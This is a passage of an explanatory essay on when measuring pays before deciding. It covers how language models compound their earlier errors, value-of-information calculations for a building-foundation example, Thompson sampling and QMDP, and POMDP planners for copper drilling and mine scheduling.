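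The clearest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones comes from Sinha and colleagues, who planted errors in the model's history. Their task requires no guessing, because the model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. It then gets one word per turn and has to keep a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error isn't automatically counted again. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

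Keeping a running total is very different from writing a building plan. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled this pattern, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes roughly 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's previous responses.

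*TurnBench-MS* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over several rounds, suggests that errors also become harder to correct over time. In the round after a first error, models' conclusions were wrong 65% to 70% of the time, and this rose to nearly 100% by the fifth round. But the puzzles a model still gets wrong after several rounds are probably harder, which would raise the error rate even if earlier errors had no influence.

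In long agent runs, the model can also treat its own progress as confirmation of an assumption. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists false assumptions, including made-up software functions, among its types of failure. It describes agents that commit to an assumption early, reuse it over many steps and take intermediate results as support for it. In the building example, a delivery of concrete for the footings is no evidence about the ground, though it might seem to confirm that the plan is on track.

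### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their working didn't refer back to those answers, so they resisted the errors by ignoring them rather than by finding and correcting them. Telling the models to recheck the previous total made almost no difference, and they sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.

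*Reasoning Shift* (2026) provides more direct evidence of revision. It took two models' partial workings on mathematics problems, added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, and let it continue. Both models became more accurate. But when the prompt contained a lot of additional text, the models were less likely to start such checks themselves, and the added sentence helped less. A planner that has accumulated a long project record is in much the same position.

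GPT-5.2 also disowned an earlier statement in Huang and colleagues' filler test, in one case apologizing for its previous replies and calling them unrelated garbage. That error was easy to spot, but a guess that a building stands on firm ground is plausible.

The reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' conversations, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning may have helped more with the running totals in the dictionary task because the model had the dictionary and every word so far at each turn, so it could ignore its past answers and recalculate the total. In the conversations, the models had to respond before the user had supplied all the facts, and they could not derive the missing ones by reasoning.

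If a plot has not been surveyed, further reasoning can at best lead the model to notice this and stop. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, tests something similar by asking models for work whose formal preconditions have not been met. Models often produced the work anyway, and turning on their reasoning mode improved results only slightly.

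## What a measurement is worth

A planner that has noticed that nobody surveyed the plot still has to decide what to do about it. It can pay for the survey or pick a foundation without one. With the prices used so far, there are four obvious ways to handle the plot:

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Assume the likelier ground (firm) and pour footings | 22 |
| Draw a ground condition at random and build for it | 20.8 |
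| Drive piles without a survey | 18 |
| Survey first, then choose | 13.4 |

The last figure is the average cost of 12.4 for a builder who knows the ground, plus 1 for the survey.

The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if one learns a fact before deciding. Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966, and the calculation has hardly changed since. Let $S$ be the state of the ground, $a$ the choice of foundation, $C(a,S)$ the resulting cost and $O$ the result of the measurement. Then

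$$\text{value of information} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a,S)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_O\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a,S)\mid O]\Big].$$

Without a survey, the builder's best choice is piles, at a cost of 18. Knowing the ground beforehand lowers the expected cost to 12.4, so perfect information is worth 18 − 12.4 = 5.6. The survey costs 1, so it leaves the builder 4.6 better off on average.

The survey's value is what it saves over the best choice available without it, which may not be the choice the builder would have made. If the builder was about to pour footings, the survey saves 22 − 12.4 = 9.6, but the builder could have saved 4 of that for nothing by switching to piles.

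The survey's value of 5.6 comes entirely from the plots that turn out to be firm, where the builder can skip the piles and save 8 (0.7 × 8 = 5.6). The survey doesn't reduce the risk of a building sinking, because without it the builder would drive piles anyway, which already prevents sinking.

### A borehole that is sometimes wrong

Real measurements make mistakes. Suppose the builder can't get the perfect survey and has to rely on a borehole that gives the right answer 90% of the time, on firm and soft ground alike. It will report "firm" on 66% of plots, which is 63% that are firm and 3% that are soft. After such a report, the probability of soft ground is 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%, and footings are clearly the better choice. After a report of "soft" the probability is about 79%, so the builder drives piles. The expected cost before the price of the borehole is

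$$0.63\cdot10 + 0.03\cdot50 + 0.34\cdot18 = 13.92,$$

which makes the borehole worth 18 − 13.92 = 4.08. Being wrong one time in ten costs it about a quarter of the perfect survey's value.

For this plot, a less accurate drill is worth less, and its value reaches zero at an accuracy of about 63%, well above the 50% of a random guess. Footings have an expected cost of $10 + 40p$ when the probability of soft ground is $p$, so they beat piles only if $p$ is below 0.2. A drill that is right 60% of the time lowers $p$ from 30% to about 22% when it reports firm ground. The builder would drive piles after either report, so the drill is worthless, even though it reduces the entropy of the forecast by about 0.02 bits.

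### When the survey pays

The probability of soft ground was 0.3 by assumption. With a general probability $p$, the perfect survey followed by the right foundation costs

$$1 + 10(1-p) + 18p = 11 + 8p.$$

If $p$ is below 0.2, the alternative to surveying is footings, which cost $10+40p$, and the survey is cheaper when $p$ is above 1/32 (about 0.031). If $p$ is above 0.2, the alternative is piles, which cost 18, and the survey is cheaper when $p$ is below 7/8 (0.875).

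| Probability of soft ground | Best choice without a survey | Value of perfect information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Footings, 10.8 | 0.64 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.1 | Footings, 14 | 3.2 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | Either, 18 | 6.4 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.3 | Piles, 18 | 5.6 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.5 | Piles, 18 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | Piles, 18 | 0.8 | 0.47 bits |

The survey is worth most at a probability of 0.2, where the builder has no preference between the two foundations. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is highest at 0.5, where the builder already leans fairly strongly towards piles. A planner that measured whatever it was most uncertain about would therefore sometimes pay for the wrong measurement.

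The range also means that the builder doesn't need a precise probability. The survey is worth its price at both 0.15 and 0.4, so the builder can order it without knowing which is closer. A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to measure, even if deciding what to build would take a more precise one.

A measurement is worth nothing, however accurate, if it won't change what gets built. If the law requires piles in that district, the builder will drive piles whatever the survey shows. The survey is also worth nothing if the result arrives after the concrete has set, or if nobody on the project would change the design because of it.

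Leaving aside the time and money it takes, a measurement can't be worth less than nothing. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) prove this for planning problems with many steps in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*. The main idea is that the planner could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, which leaves it no worse off. The proof assumes that measuring doesn't change the planner's options or their prices. If an insurer could demand to see a builder's survey and raise the premium, the builder might be better off not knowing what the survey would show.

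### The argument that some planners never measure

All of these calculations compare costs across both states of the ground. Many planners don't do that. They fill in the missing fact, by assuming the likeliest value or by drawing one, and then look for the best plan given that value. There is a short argument that such a planner will never order a survey:

- In a world where every fact is known, a survey only adds cost. On firm ground the best plan costs 10, and the same plan with a survey costs 11. On soft ground the figures are 18 and 19.
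- The planner always outputs the best plan for some fully known world.
- Therefore it never outputs a plan that contains a survey.

A planner will skip the survey whether it always assumes firm ground, always assumes soft ground or flips a coin. Raising the cost of repairs from 40 to 4,000 wouldn't change this, because a survey would still add cost in each of the two known worlds. Better search wouldn't help either, since a planner that is better at finding the best plan for a known world will leave the survey out more reliably.

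Arora and colleagues, who work on robots, prove a version of this result with a lower bound on the loss. They call an action informative if it yields an observation but is never part of the best plan when the state is known. If such an action is worth more than it costs, a planner of this kind loses at least the difference. For the plot, the difference is 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, which is exactly what the pessimist loses by driving piles everywhere. The planner that draws the ground condition at random loses 7.4, and the optimist loses 8.6.

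In one example, a drone looks for a car on a grid of nine cells. It gains 100 points for reaching the car and loses 1 for each move. It can also give up 2 points to climb and see where the car is. A planner that assumes a location sends the drone straight there, as it would if the location were known, so the drone never climbs. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) describes the same weakness in a policy that treats the most likely state as the true one. Because the policy takes no action to gain information, its belief may never change, and it can get stuck in a poor state.

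The premise that a survey only adds cost is sometimes false. If the building authority won't issue a permit without a ground report, the survey is part of the best plan even when everyone knows the ground is firm. Useful work can also produce information as a by-product. A builder who digs trenches for footings will see what the ground is like, perhaps early enough to switch to piles. Arora and colleagues accept that planners built on fully known worlds do quite well when the rewarding actions also supply the information needed.

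### Thompson sampling, once and a hundred times

Thompson sampling, which acts on a single draw from the current belief, costs 20.8 on the plot. It satisfies both premises of the argument, so it never orders the survey. It does much better when choices repeat, because it updates the belief after each result before drawing again.

Suppose the builder has an estate of a hundred plots that are either all firm or all soft, with the same probabilities as before. Suppose also that a building on the wrong footings starts to sink before work on the next one begins, and that driving piles reveals nothing about the ground. If the estate is soft, the sampling planner will sooner or later draw "firm", pour footings, pay 50 instead of 18 and use piles from then on. If the estate is firm, it may drive piles on a plot or two before it first tries footings and learns that they hold. Compared with a builder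 who knew the ground from the start, it pays on average

$$0.3\cdot32 + 0.7\cdot\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}\cdot8 = 9.6 + 2.4 = 12$$

more over the whole estate, or 0.12 per plot. Its average cost per plot is then about 12.52, against 18 for a builder who always drives piles. A single survey of the estate would have done the job for 1 instead of 12, but the sampling planner's loss is small enough to live with.

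That depends on how much the one mistake costs. If a repair costs 4,000, the sampling planner still can't detect that the estate is soft until one building sinks, so its average extra cost rises from 12 to 1,200. Its total would then be 24.4 per plot, more than the cost of driving piles everywhere without finding out whether the ground is soft.

Thompson sampling can be slow even when tries are easy and unlimited. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with a number of ordinary actions, one of which is the winner, and an extra action that never gives the highest reward but whose reward reveals the winner. Thompson sampling never picks the extra action, because no hypothesis makes it the best. Instead, it rules out the ordinary actions one at a time. With a hundred of them, it needs about fifty tries on average to find the winner, whereas the extra action would reveal it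 in one.

### QMDP and the option of waiting

A more careful planner keeps the whole belief and scores each possible next step against every state. QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, works like this. It is a shortcut for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are models of sequential decisions where the state is hidden and the planner has to infer it from observations. Exact solutions are expensive, so QMDP solves the much easier version in which the state is visible and averages the results:

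$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ under the current belief, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total cost of taking step $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as well as possible with $s$ known. The flaw is the assumption that $s$ will be known after that step. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the method as treating all partial observability as disappearing after a single step.

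To see whether the argument covers QMDP, we can calculate the scores QMDP gives the options for the plot, adding the option to wait a day at a cost of 0.1.

| Next step | Total cost if firm | Total cost if soft | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour footings | 10 | 50 | 22 |
| Drive piles | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Survey | 11 | 19 | 13.4 |
| Wait a day | 10.1 | 18.1 | 12.5 |

Without the option to wait, QMDP orders the survey and its score of 13.4 is correct, so the argument doesn't cover this case. QMDP averages over both worlds, and the step with the best average may not be the best step in either.

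If waiting is an option, QMDP chooses it. Waiting scores 12.5 because QMDP assumes that the builder will know the state of the ground tomorrow, although waiting reveals nothing about it. The next morning the belief is still 0.7 and 0.3 and the scores are the same, so QMDP chooses to wait again, and it will do so forever at a cost of 0.1 a day. It would also choose a broken drill at 0.5 over the perfect survey at 1, because it scores every harmless step as though that step ended the uncertainty. When waiting was not an option, QMDP chose the survey only because it was the cheapest way to put off the decision.

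Published accounts tend to slightly overstate this failure. Arora and colleagues use a well-known puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. In their version, opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns none, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that no planner in the family, including QMDP, would ever listen. By their formula, however, listening scores 99 and opening either door scores 50, so QMDP would listen. Their conclusion holds for a planner that fixes the tiger's position first. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes the defect more precisely, as a failure to account for how future observations might refine what the planner knows. QMDP may well take a measurement, but it can't distinguish measuring from waiting. To make that distinction, a planner has to predict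 how each possible result would change its belief, as the borehole calculation did.

### Language models that copy engineers

One objection is that language models do propose ground surveys. A model asked for a plan to build a house may well put "commission a site investigation" near the top. It was trained on plans by engineers, who order surveys, so it writes what they would write. It isn't searching for the best plan in a known world, so the premise that it always outputs such a plan is false.

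This seems right, but how far it holds depends on what the engineers knew when they wrote. Ortega and colleagues show that if the experts in the training data knew the hidden fact, then drawing an action from a model of those experts amounts to Thompson sampling, which here means drawing a possible state of the ground and then doing what an expert would do on that ground. An engineer who already has the survey report writes "pour shallow footings" without ordering another survey, while one writing at the start of a project doesn't know the ground and includes a survey. A model trained on both kinds of text will sometimes measure and sometimes guess, in proportions that depend on the text rather than the costs on this plot. It may recommend a survey for a garden shed and leave one out for an unusual job where engineers have no settled habit.

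The argument still applies to any part of the system that optimizes after something has filled the gap. If the model has already written that the ground is firm and hands the plan to a conventional planning program, that program has no reason to add a survey. The same goes for software that picks the cheapest of several plans. Suppose the model proposes a survey half the time and reports its expected cost honestly as 13.4. The other half of the time it draws a ground condition, gets "firm" with probability 0.7 and reports 10. Out of five such plans, at least one will assume firm ground with probability

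$$1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88,$$

and that plan looks cheapest. The model wrote a survey into half of its plans, and the selection step threw the survey out nearly nine times in ten.

### Planning on the average

Some ways of fixing an unknown do no harm to the decision itself. Suppose the builder has settled on piles and has to order them before anyone knows how deep the firm layer is. It is 6 or 10 meters down, with equal probability. Piles that are too long need cutting and piles that are too short need splicing, and the cost of either is the square of the error in meters. If the builder orders length $x$, the expected cost is

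$$\tfrac12(x-6)^2 + \tfrac12(x-10)^2 = (x-8)^2 + 4.$$

The best order is 8 meters. A planner that replaced the unknown depth with its average and then optimized would also order 8 meters, even though the firm layer is certainly not at that depth.

Economists call this certainty equivalence. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* credits the result to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. They showed that it holds over many periods if costs are quadratic and the system is linear. For such problems, the planner makes the best decisions by optimizing as if it had perfect foresight and then substituting its forecasts for the true values.

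With other costs, planning from the average can lead to a worse choice. If splicing a short pile costs four times as much as cutting a long one by the same amount, the best order is 9.2 meters, with an expected cost of 6.4. Ordering the average length of 8 meters has an expected cost of 10. A set of lecture notes titled *Certainty equivalence* has a more extreme example. In a version with convenient numbers, an unknown quantity is −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 99 in the remaining case, so its average is 0. The planner must choose −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance between its choice and the true value. Both choices are equally far from the average, but the expected loss is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1. A planner that works from the average could therefore choose +1 and have almost three times the expected loss of the better choice.

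Even when the shortcut picks the right action, it leaves out the value of measuring. The builder who orders 8-meter piles is always off by 2 meters, at a cost of 4. A survey would reduce that cost to zero, so it is worth 4. But a planner that assumes a depth of 8 meters predicts zero cost without a survey, so it has no reason to buy one. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) distinguishes a single action from a strategy, a rule that makes successive actions depend on information. Ordering 8 meters is an action, while surveying and then ordering whatever length the survey gives is a strategy. A planner has to compare the two to calculate what the survey is worth.

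### Survey spending and cost overruns on real projects

Civil engineers have some data on whether real projects measure enough. Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis (2020), in *Cost Overruns in Tunnelling Projects*, use 51 cases collected by an earlier researcher, Clayton, and relate each project's spending on ground investigation to how far its final cost exceeded the estimate. If $g$ is the spending as a percentage of project cost, their curve for the average overrun, also in percent, is

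$$27.55 - 8.69\ln g.$$

Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis's average curve predicts an overrun of about 28% for projects that spend 1% on investigation, 22% for those that spend 2%, and 12% for those that spend 6%. Each doubling of the spending goes with a fall of about 6 percentage points, so the first money spent appears to reduce overruns the most. They recommend spending 5–6%, which they associate with overruns below 10%, somewhat lower than the curve predicts.

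These are correlations. A client who pays for a thorough investigation may also hire better designers and allow more time, in which case the curve would overstate the benefit of the boreholes. Difficult ground biases the curve in the other direction, because it tends to lead to both more drilling and more problems.

Whether the Channel Tunnel's overrun falls above or below the average curve depends on how inflation is treated. Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis estimate that the tunnel's investigations cost about £80 million, or 1.87% of the expected construction cost. They compare this with a construction overrun of 66%, far above the curve. When they adjust for inflation, the overrun falls to 17%, which would put the tunnel below it. The tunnel also shows that surveys can miss problems. Engineers drilled 116 boreholes at sea and 70 on land over several decades, and still missed a stretch several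 kilometers long where water poured in.

Other evidence supports smaller budgets. ISSMGE's *Study of the efficiency of site investigation practices (PR 60)* summarizes a 1994 report on 58 British highway projects. Half of the projects overran the tender price by more than 23%, and half of the increases were related to the ground, but an investigation budget of 1–2% of the tender seemed adequate at many sites. The National Academies report that claims, change orders and overruns from subsurface conditions came to at most 1% of American transport agencies' total construction budgets, although the share on individual projects was probably much higher.

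A measurement can also reduce an overrun without reducing the cost. Paraskevopoulou and Boutsis calculate what a 3-kilometer section of the Olmos tunnel in Peru would have been expected to cost after investigations of different sizes. With three boreholes, which cost about £3 million, the estimate for excavation and temporary support is £90.8 million. With five, which cost about £5 million, it is £95.2 million. In both cases, the cost calculated from the ground the tunnelers met is £105.2 million. The two extra boreholes reduce the overrun by £4.4 million only by raising the estimate. The higher estimate helps whoever has to arrange the loan, but the value of information, as Howard defined it, counts only what changes because someone decides differently. A measurement can have that value even when it doesn't reduce overruns. A builder who drives piles on every plot never has an overrun and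 never pays for a survey, but spends 4.6 more per plot than one who surveys first.

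## Planning where to drill: measurement as an action

The builder needed one measurement to make one decision. A company looking for copper may drill dozens of holes, and each result affects where it should drill next and whether it should keep drilling.

Many companies plan drilling much like a planner that fills in an unknown and then optimizes. According to *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (Caers, 2025), they typically turn their geophysical data into a single model of the subsurface, interpret it once and drill where it looks most promising. Often the drill hits nothing of interest, and they go on to the next target without working out why. Caers also describes how a company can end up treating a shape that somebody drew as data, after the people who made the interpretation leave and their colleagues forget the reasons for it.

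Caers, a geoscientist at Stanford, has helped to develop planners that keep several interpretations open and treat drilling as one of their possible actions.

### Searching over beliefs

These planners solve partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the problems for which QMDP is a shortcut. A POMDP has the following parts:

| Part | Building plot | Copper prospect |
|---|---|---|
| States | Firm or soft ground | Every possible map of the ore |
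| Actions | Survey, pour footings, drive piles | Drill at some location, develop a mine, walk away |
| Observations | The survey's result | Thickness and grade of the ore in the hole |
| Transitions (what actions change) | The ground stays as it is | The ore stays as it is, but the rigs move |
| Reward | Minus the cost | Revenue minus the cost of mining and drilling |

The planner never sees the state. It starts with a belief $b$, and after taking action $a$ and observing $o$ it computes a new one:

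$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o\mid s'',a)\,\sum_s T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action turns state $s$ into $s'$, and $Z(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. Drilling doesn't change the ground, so the sum over $s$ is just the old belief. For the borehole that is right nine times in ten, the formula again gives a 4.5% chance of soft ground after a report of "firm". The new belief contains everything in the past results that matters for later decisions, so the planner can discard the results.

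Let $c(b,a)$ be the expected cost of an action under belief $b$, and $b_{a,o}$ the belief after observing $o$. The lowest expected total cost from $b$ onwards is then

$$V(b)=\min_a\Big[c(b,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big],$$

where the second term is zero once the builder has chosen a foundation.

The formula needs no separate term for measurement or bonus for learning. A survey is an action with a cost, and its benefit enters through the second term, because the planner can choose a different foundation after each result. Waiting a day adds a cost and leaves the belief unchanged, so this planner, unlike QMDP, never waits.

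Searching over sequences can also justify a measurement that looks worthless by itself. Suppose each borehole costs 0.5, their errors are independent, and the first indicates soft ground, which raises the probability of soft ground to 79%. If a second borehole also indicates soft ground, the builder will drive piles. If it indicates firm ground, the two results cancel, the probability returns to 30%, and piles are still the better foundation. Since the builder would drive piles either way, the second borehole is worth nothing if no other can follow.

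At 30%, however, one more borehole and then the right foundation would cost 0.5 + 13.92 = 14.42 on average, instead of 18. The second report will be "firm" with a probability of about 26.5%, so the expected cost of continuing is at most

$$0.5+0.735\cdot18+0.265\cdot14.42\approx17.55.$$

That is less than 18, so the second borehole is worth drilling because a third might follow. A planner that valued each measurement separately would have stopped after the first.

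### Four hypotheses about a copper deposit

In *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024) built a planner of this kind for Zambia's Copperbelt, where rich ore lies in thin layers as deep as 1,500 meters and surface measurements don't always detect it. The planner allows for several possible accounts of the deposit, whereas an earlier version assumed that geologists had already settled on the right one.

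Two features make ore valuable in the paper's simplified geology. A graben is a strip of land that has sunk between faults, and the ore layer is thicker there. A geochemical domain is an area where copper-bearing fluids have altered the rock and raised its grade (copper content). The four hypotheses are the possible combinations of one or two grabens with one or two geochemical domains. They don't specify the position or shape of these features.

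The model represents the deposit as a map of 32 by 32 cells, each with a thickness and a grade. Both vary according to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole maps in which nearby cells tend to have similar values. In the model's arbitrary units, the average thickness is 7.5 inside a graben and 1 outside, and the average grade is 0.085 inside a geochemical domain and 0 outside.

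A borehole measures the thickness and grade in one cell almost without error, and shows whether that cell belongs to a graben or a geochemical domain. It also narrows the estimates for nearby cells. Each borehole changes the probabilities of the hypotheses, though none shows directly which one is right. For example, a rich hole far from the only known geochemical domain would make a second domain more likely.

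After every hole, the planner can drill again, develop the mine or abandon the project. Its reward is the expected profit minus 0.1 per hole. It finds its strategy with a solver called SARSOP, which reduces computation by considering only beliefs that a good plan could lead to. SARSOP needs a finite number of maps, drilling locations and measurements, so the planner samples possible maps, restricts the holes to a grid and clusters the possible measurements. After drilling a hole, it updates its belief with the exact measurement and solves the problem again.

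Mern and colleagues tested the planner on 17 simulated deposits, all with two grabens and two geochemical domains. They compared it with a common industry practice, drilling on a regular grid. The grid had six rows of six holes, and the decision to develop or walk away came after drilling. The planner started with all four hypotheses, including the right one. It reached the same decision accuracy with fewer than half as many holes, and in one run it made its decision after nine.

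Some of this saving comes from being allowed to stop early, since the grid had to use all 36 holes before any decision. The paper also tracks the error in the estimated ore value after each hole, which is a fairer comparison, and reports a clear improvement there too. A grid with its own stopping rule would have shown how much of the reduction in holes comes from the choice of location. Drilling is also very cheap in this model. All 36 holes cost 3.6, compared with 35 for extraction, so halving their number saves only 1.8. The saving would presumably matter more to a real company drilling to 1,500 meters.

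The planner also ruled out wrong hypotheses sooner than the grid did, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. It did this because knowing the geology helped it predict the profit. Mern and colleagues mention the option of adding a reward for reducing uncertainty, but say decision science gives no guidance on whether to include it.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so one can become nearly certain just because the others fit the data even worse. In the district with two geological maps, one map shows a riverbed, where 90% of plots are soft, and the other shows gravel, where 10% are. A builder who thinks the maps are equally likely to be right drills ten plots and finds six soft and four firm.

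| Hypothesis | Probability of these ten results in this order |
|---|---|
| Riverbed | $0.9^6\cdot0.1^4\approx0.000053$ |
| Gravel | $0.1^6\cdot0.9^4\approx0.0000007$ |
| A coin toss for every plot | $0.5^{10}\approx0.00098$ |

The builder now gives the riverbed map a probability of 98.8%. Yet coin tosses explain the results about 18 times better.

Intelligent Prospector makes the same comparison by adding a null hypothesis, a model in which thickness and grade take a realistic range of values but are scattered at random. Real geology has spatial patterns, so the null hypothesis is certainly false. If it explains the measurements much better than a geologist's hypothesis does, the geologist's hypothesis is very probably wrong too. In one example, only one of the geologist's four hypotheses was true. The null hypothesis explained the measurements better than two of the wrong ones after two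 holes and better than the third after seven, but it never did better than the true one.

The other hypotheses are compared with the null hypothesis because its likelihood falls along with theirs as measurements accumulate. The simpler rule of rejecting a hypothesis once its likelihood reaches zero doesn't work with Gaussian models, which give every measurement some probability. A low threshold is also hard to set, because any particular long series of measurements is very improbable, even under the true hypothesis.

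When this beats all of the geologists' hypotheses, the planner needs new ones. Mern and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no AI could invent them, so the system would have to alert people. Caers hopes software will help geologists generate hypotheses, and wants every hypothesis to come with a statement of which data would refute it.

The paper includes a run without the check, in which the simulated deposit had a second geochemical domain but none of the planner's hypotheses did. After a few holes, the planner concluded that the ore would be unprofitable and abandoned a highly profitable deposit. This decision was reasonable given its belief. More accurate boreholes in the same places would not have helped much, because the planner was interpreting accurate measurements with the wrong hypotheses.

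The paper then switched the check on and left the true hypothesis out in all 17 deposits. On average, the planner's holes exposed the wrong hypotheses sooner than the grid's, and the grid's holes never revealed that all of them were wrong. These results measure how quickly the check rejects hypotheses. They don't show how often it would have stopped the planner from abandoning a profitable deposit, which also depends on whether the alert comes in time.

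The test conditions were favorable, because the null hypothesis used a range of values chosen to resemble the true deposit. A company would have to estimate that range from its own drilling. The check can also miss a wrong hypothesis if it captures enough of the spatial pattern to explain the data better than random scatter does.

Mern and colleagues call uncertainty about which hypothesis is right epistemic, and the variation of thickness and grade within a hypothesis aleatoric. The second label is odd in a paper about drilling, because the copper is already in the ground and a borehole settles the grade in one place and narrows the estimate around it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen classify uncertainty by whether the modeler sees a way to reduce it, so both kinds would be epistemic here under their definitions.

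The paper's usage also shifts in its results section, which counts uncertainty among the four listed hypotheses as aleatoric and reserves "epistemic" for cases where the true hypothesis is missing. For planning, whether a possibility is on the list matters more than which label it has, because the planner can calculate what a borehole would reveal about anything its belief covers, but not about a geochemical domain that appears in none of its hypotheses.

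### The real deposit in Zambia

Mern and colleagues used an invented deposit because the real data are confidential. KoBold Metals was still appraising the Mingomba deposit in Zambia and planning a mine there. According to the paper, the algorithm helped characterize this deposit, where the ore contains more than 5% copper. Caers adds that people first reanalyzed old drilling records and formed new hypotheses, including one with a larger high-grade zone. In his account, the algorithm then chose the holes one after another. It seems to have helped map a known deposit rather than find a new one.

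Caers calls Mingomba the only significant use so far of decision-making AI in mineral exploration. But nobody outside the project can check how many holes the planner saved there, or what experienced geologists would have drilled without it. Three of the paper's five authors list KoBold as an affiliation and two list Terra AI, another company, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the 17 simulated deposits.

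### Mining as a source of measurements

Measurement continues after the drilling campaign, because extracting each block of rock reveals its grade and gives information about the blocks around it. Mine planners usually fix the order of extraction in advance, choosing a schedule that does well on average over many simulated ore bodies. *Adaptive mine planning under geological uncertainty* (Khalifi, Caers and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a copper and gold mine to compare such a schedule with a planner that decides block by block.

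To evaluate a block, the adaptive planner draws one possible ore body from its belief and simulates the grade the block would reveal. It updates the belief with that simulated grade and optimizes the plan for the rest of the mine's life given the result. It repeats this for a selection of blocks, extracts the one with the highest estimated value, and updates its belief with the real grade.

Khalifi and colleagues simulated 100 ore bodies, hid one as the truth and gave both methods the other 99. The figures are in millions of dollars, with later income discounted:

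| Method | Forecast value | Value on the hidden ore body | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 221.8 | 181.3 | 22.3% |
| Adaptive planner | 198.5 | 189.7 | 4.6% |

The difference between forecast and result shrank by 31.7 million, but 23.3 million of that came from a lower forecast. As with the extra boreholes in the Olmos tunnel, a better estimate doesn't make money by itself. The mine gained the remaining 8.4 million because the planner extracted different blocks or processed them differently.

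This result comes from one hidden ore body, and Khalifi and colleagues acknowledge that another might have given a quite different gap. They also ran cases in which the true grades were systematically higher or lower than the planner expected. The adaptive planner earned 44.6 million more than the fixed schedule when the true grades were 10% lower, and 24.1 million more when they were 10% higher.

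A company could also update its geological model every year and compute a new fixed schedule, without considering in advance what each block would reveal. The paper leaves that comparison to later work, so some or even most of the benefit might come from learning and replanning alone. Planning for information also took about 60 processor-hours, compared with a few minutes for the fixed schedule.

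### Ranking holes without a full plan

Companies can also rank possible drill holes without searching over sequences of them. In *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data*, Veshchezerova, Barashov and colleagues (2026) did this for Kogodai, a copper prospect in Kazakhstan with 45 existing drill holes. They trained a neural network on copper measurements from holes and trenches and on electrical surveys of the ground. They then drew many versions of the network's parameters to get a predicted grade for each block of ground and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction was.

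The result separates places where several kinds of data support a high grade from places where the prediction is high but poorly supported. A company that wants ore soon would drill where the support is strong, and one that wants a better picture of the deposit would drill where it is weak. Among the blocks already sampled, the network marked about 75% of the ore-bearing ones and about 9% of the barren ones as promising. It may be less reliable elsewhere, partly because earlier drillers had mostly analyzed core with visible sulfides, so the training data overrepresent that kind of rock.

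Veshchezerova and colleagues also describe a ranking method called efficacy of information. It simulates each candidate hole in many plausible versions of the deposit and calculates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about a quantity such as tonnage. It doesn't assess whether the result would change the decision to develop a mine. Caers recommends targeting different uncertainties as a project advances, first the geological hypotheses, then the volume of the deposit and finally its grade.

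### What the planner cannot supply

Searching over beliefs exactly quickly takes too much computation. If a planner can choose from 36 locations and each hole is either rich or poor, there are about 1.4 billion possible sequences of five holes and their results. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) cites a proof that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited. Roughly, the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

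Practical systems therefore use approximations. SARSOP ignores most beliefs, and Khalifi and colleagues' planner simulates only one possible grade for each block it considers. An approximation may undervalue a measurement whose benefit comes several steps later, like the second borehole on the plot.

People also have to supply the model by listing the possible states, giving each a starting probability and specifying how likely every observation is in every state. If a drill is right 60% of the time but the model puts its accuracy at 90%, the planner will drill once, give the result too much weight and pour footings on ground that has a 22% chance of being soft, even though its belief update contains no error.

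### A language model with an explicit belief

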